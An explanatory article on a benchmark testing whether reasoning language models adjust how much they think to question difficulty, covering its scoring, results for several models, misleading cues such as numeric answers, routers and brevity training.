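The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 subject areas and 133 easy mathematics problems. One question is how many centimeters long a 1-meter steel rod is. The language model Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions and their answers. The researchers kept a question only if the model then answered it correctly all eight times it was tried.

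The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 types, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. To find puzzles on which thinking clearly helps, the researchers started with 100 types and kept those on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 percentage points.

On the easy half, a right answer earns less the more the model thinks. The researchers calculate the share of answers that are right and use fewer than *t* thinking tokens, then average this over every *t* up to 1,000. For a single right answer with *k* thinking tokens, this comes to

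score = 1 − k/1,000, or 0 if k is 1,000 or more.

A right answer with no thinking earns 1, one with 200 thinking tokens earns 0.8, and one with 1,500 earns nothing. The score on the hard half is simply accuracy. If *E* is the easy score and *H* the hard one, the combined score is

2EH / (E + H).

This average stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for failing one half by excelling at the other.

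| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
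| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

Qwen3-8B got almost the same combined score with its thinking on or off, because each setting failed a different half of the test. OpenAI's o3 did best. It averaged 235 thinking tokens on easy questions and wrote an average of about 6,300 tokens on hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, the averages were 154 and about 5,000. Both OpenAI models adjusted their effort to the question without a router or instructions from the user.

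Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that thinking models often write hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without doing better. But in their results, thinking raised accuracy on the easy half by 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3-8B used 1,588 tokens for its gain, or about 1.4 points per 1,000 tokens. A user who considers one point of accuracy worth 1,000 tokens, as in the example above, would be better off leaving thinking on. This still counts as a serious failure on the benchmark, because anything beyond 1,000 tokens scores zero. That limit is reasonable for a person waiting to convert meters to centimeters, but it is a judgment about what people want.

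Some of the extra thinking caused mistakes. The researchers generated 128 responses per model to find questions on which the two modes reliably differed. On several of these questions, the model reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. These are selected cases, and on average Qwen3 gained more right answers from the extra thinking than it lost.

The benchmark's design also makes choosing when to think easier than it is in practice. Almost every question is either one that a fast model always gets right or one from a type of puzzle picked because fast models fail at it, so a model could do well by recognizing mazes and competition problems. The benchmark has few questions that need finer judgment, such as a tax question or a bug report that looks routine but isn't.

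### Cues that mislead

If a model judged well, it would think longest where thinking helped most. Aggarwal and colleagues compared subject areas on the easy half and found that models thought more about engineering and economics than about history, but the amount of thinking did not correlate significantly with the accuracy it added (correlation of 0.29).

This result is weaker than it looks. The fast mode already gets about 95% of the easy questions right, so there is little accuracy to gain in any subject. The comparison also covered few subject areas, so it could easily have missed a modest link. The researchers report that a correlation of −0.46 between thinking and accuracy was not significant either, though it would have been with 20 or more subject areas.

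Their experiment with multiple-choice questions is more convincing because they changed only the number of irrelevant options. Each extra option made models think for about 42 more tokens. Going from 4 options to 12 would therefore add more than 300 tokens, although the right answer and the knowledge needed to find it would stay the same.

Models also thought longer when the answer was a number, even a plain fact that needed no calculation. A person who asks for the year of a treaty may therefore wait longer than one who asks who signed it. For four of the five models examined, the extra thinking did not improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematics leads models to treat a number as a sign that they need to calculate. GPT-OSS-20B thought ten times as much about the easy mathematics problems as about the general questions.

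A phrase in the prompt can also change how long a model thinks. Adding "Don't overthink" made Qwen3 models think 23% less on the easy half of the questions with no loss of accuracy, but lowered their accuracy on the hard half by 1.1 points. "Let's think step by step", a phrase people once used to improve answers, made the models think 10% longer on easy questions and slightly lowered their accuracy. Since a few words could shorten the thinking this much with little loss of accuracy, the models weren't choosing the best length on their own.

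### Adding a router or more training

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could choose between fast and slow mode for Qwen3. They used a publicly available router that labels each question simple or complex, and sent the simple ones to fast mode and the complex ones to slow mode. The figures are averages over several Qwen3 models.

| Who chooses | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined |
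|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 94.5 | 13.7% | 23.7 |
| Always slow | 1,544 | 17.1 | 45.9% | 24.3 |
| Trained router | 876 | 55.2 | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| Fast on the easy half, slow on the hard half | 0 | 94.5 | 45.9% | 61.2 |

The router nearly doubled the combined score and did much better than chance. Judging by the token counts, it sent a little over half of the easy questions and about nine in ten of the hard ones to slow mode. Randomly sending 57% of all questions to slow mode would have got about 32% of the hard ones right, compared with the router's 41.7%. The router's main fault was using slow mode for many questions that didn't need it, though it seldom made the opposite mistake.

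The researchers' oracle, in the last row, assigns a mode to each half of the benchmark, not to each question, so it isn't a true upper limit. A perfect judge would also let the model think about the few easy questions it gets wrong in fast mode.

Training a model to be brief had mixed results. The researchers tested six pairings of five published methods with two models, and accuracy on the hard half fell in five of the six, by as much as 13.1 points for Qwen3-8B. The exception was AdaptThink, which gives a fixed bonus for skipping thought. It cut thinking on the easy half by 82% and raised accuracy on the hard half by 1.8 points. It cut thinking by only 37% on questions outside mathematics, which were not part of its training, so learning to recognize easy mathematics problems does not necessarily teach a model to recognize easy questions in general.

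### Can current models switch?

Language models can now shift between fast and slow answering, but they choose between them imperfectly. By 2025 o3 was already writing far more on hard questions than on easy ones, and Claude can now skip thinking altogether at low or medium effort. The best evidence of imperfect choices comes from easy questions that look like hard ones because they have, for example, a numerical answer or a long list of options. Models tend to think too much on these questions, which wastes time and money more often than it reduces accuracy.

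There is less evidence that models make the more serious mistake of answering too quickly. Complaints about the GPT-5 router suggest that it did, but we can't tell from a complaint whether more thinking would have helped. OptimalThinkingBench can't answer this for current models, because the newest ones it tested date from 2025. Researchers would have to compare a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort, where it can choose how much to think, with a random mixture of low and high effort. They would also need to include requests for advice and other questions without a single right answer.

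OpenAI has also made the choice less important. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it continues to think, and then add what it finds. People can stop reading after the first lines if their question is simple, or wait for the rest if it is harder. The model still has to decide when to stop thinking, but it can now do so after the person sees an answer.
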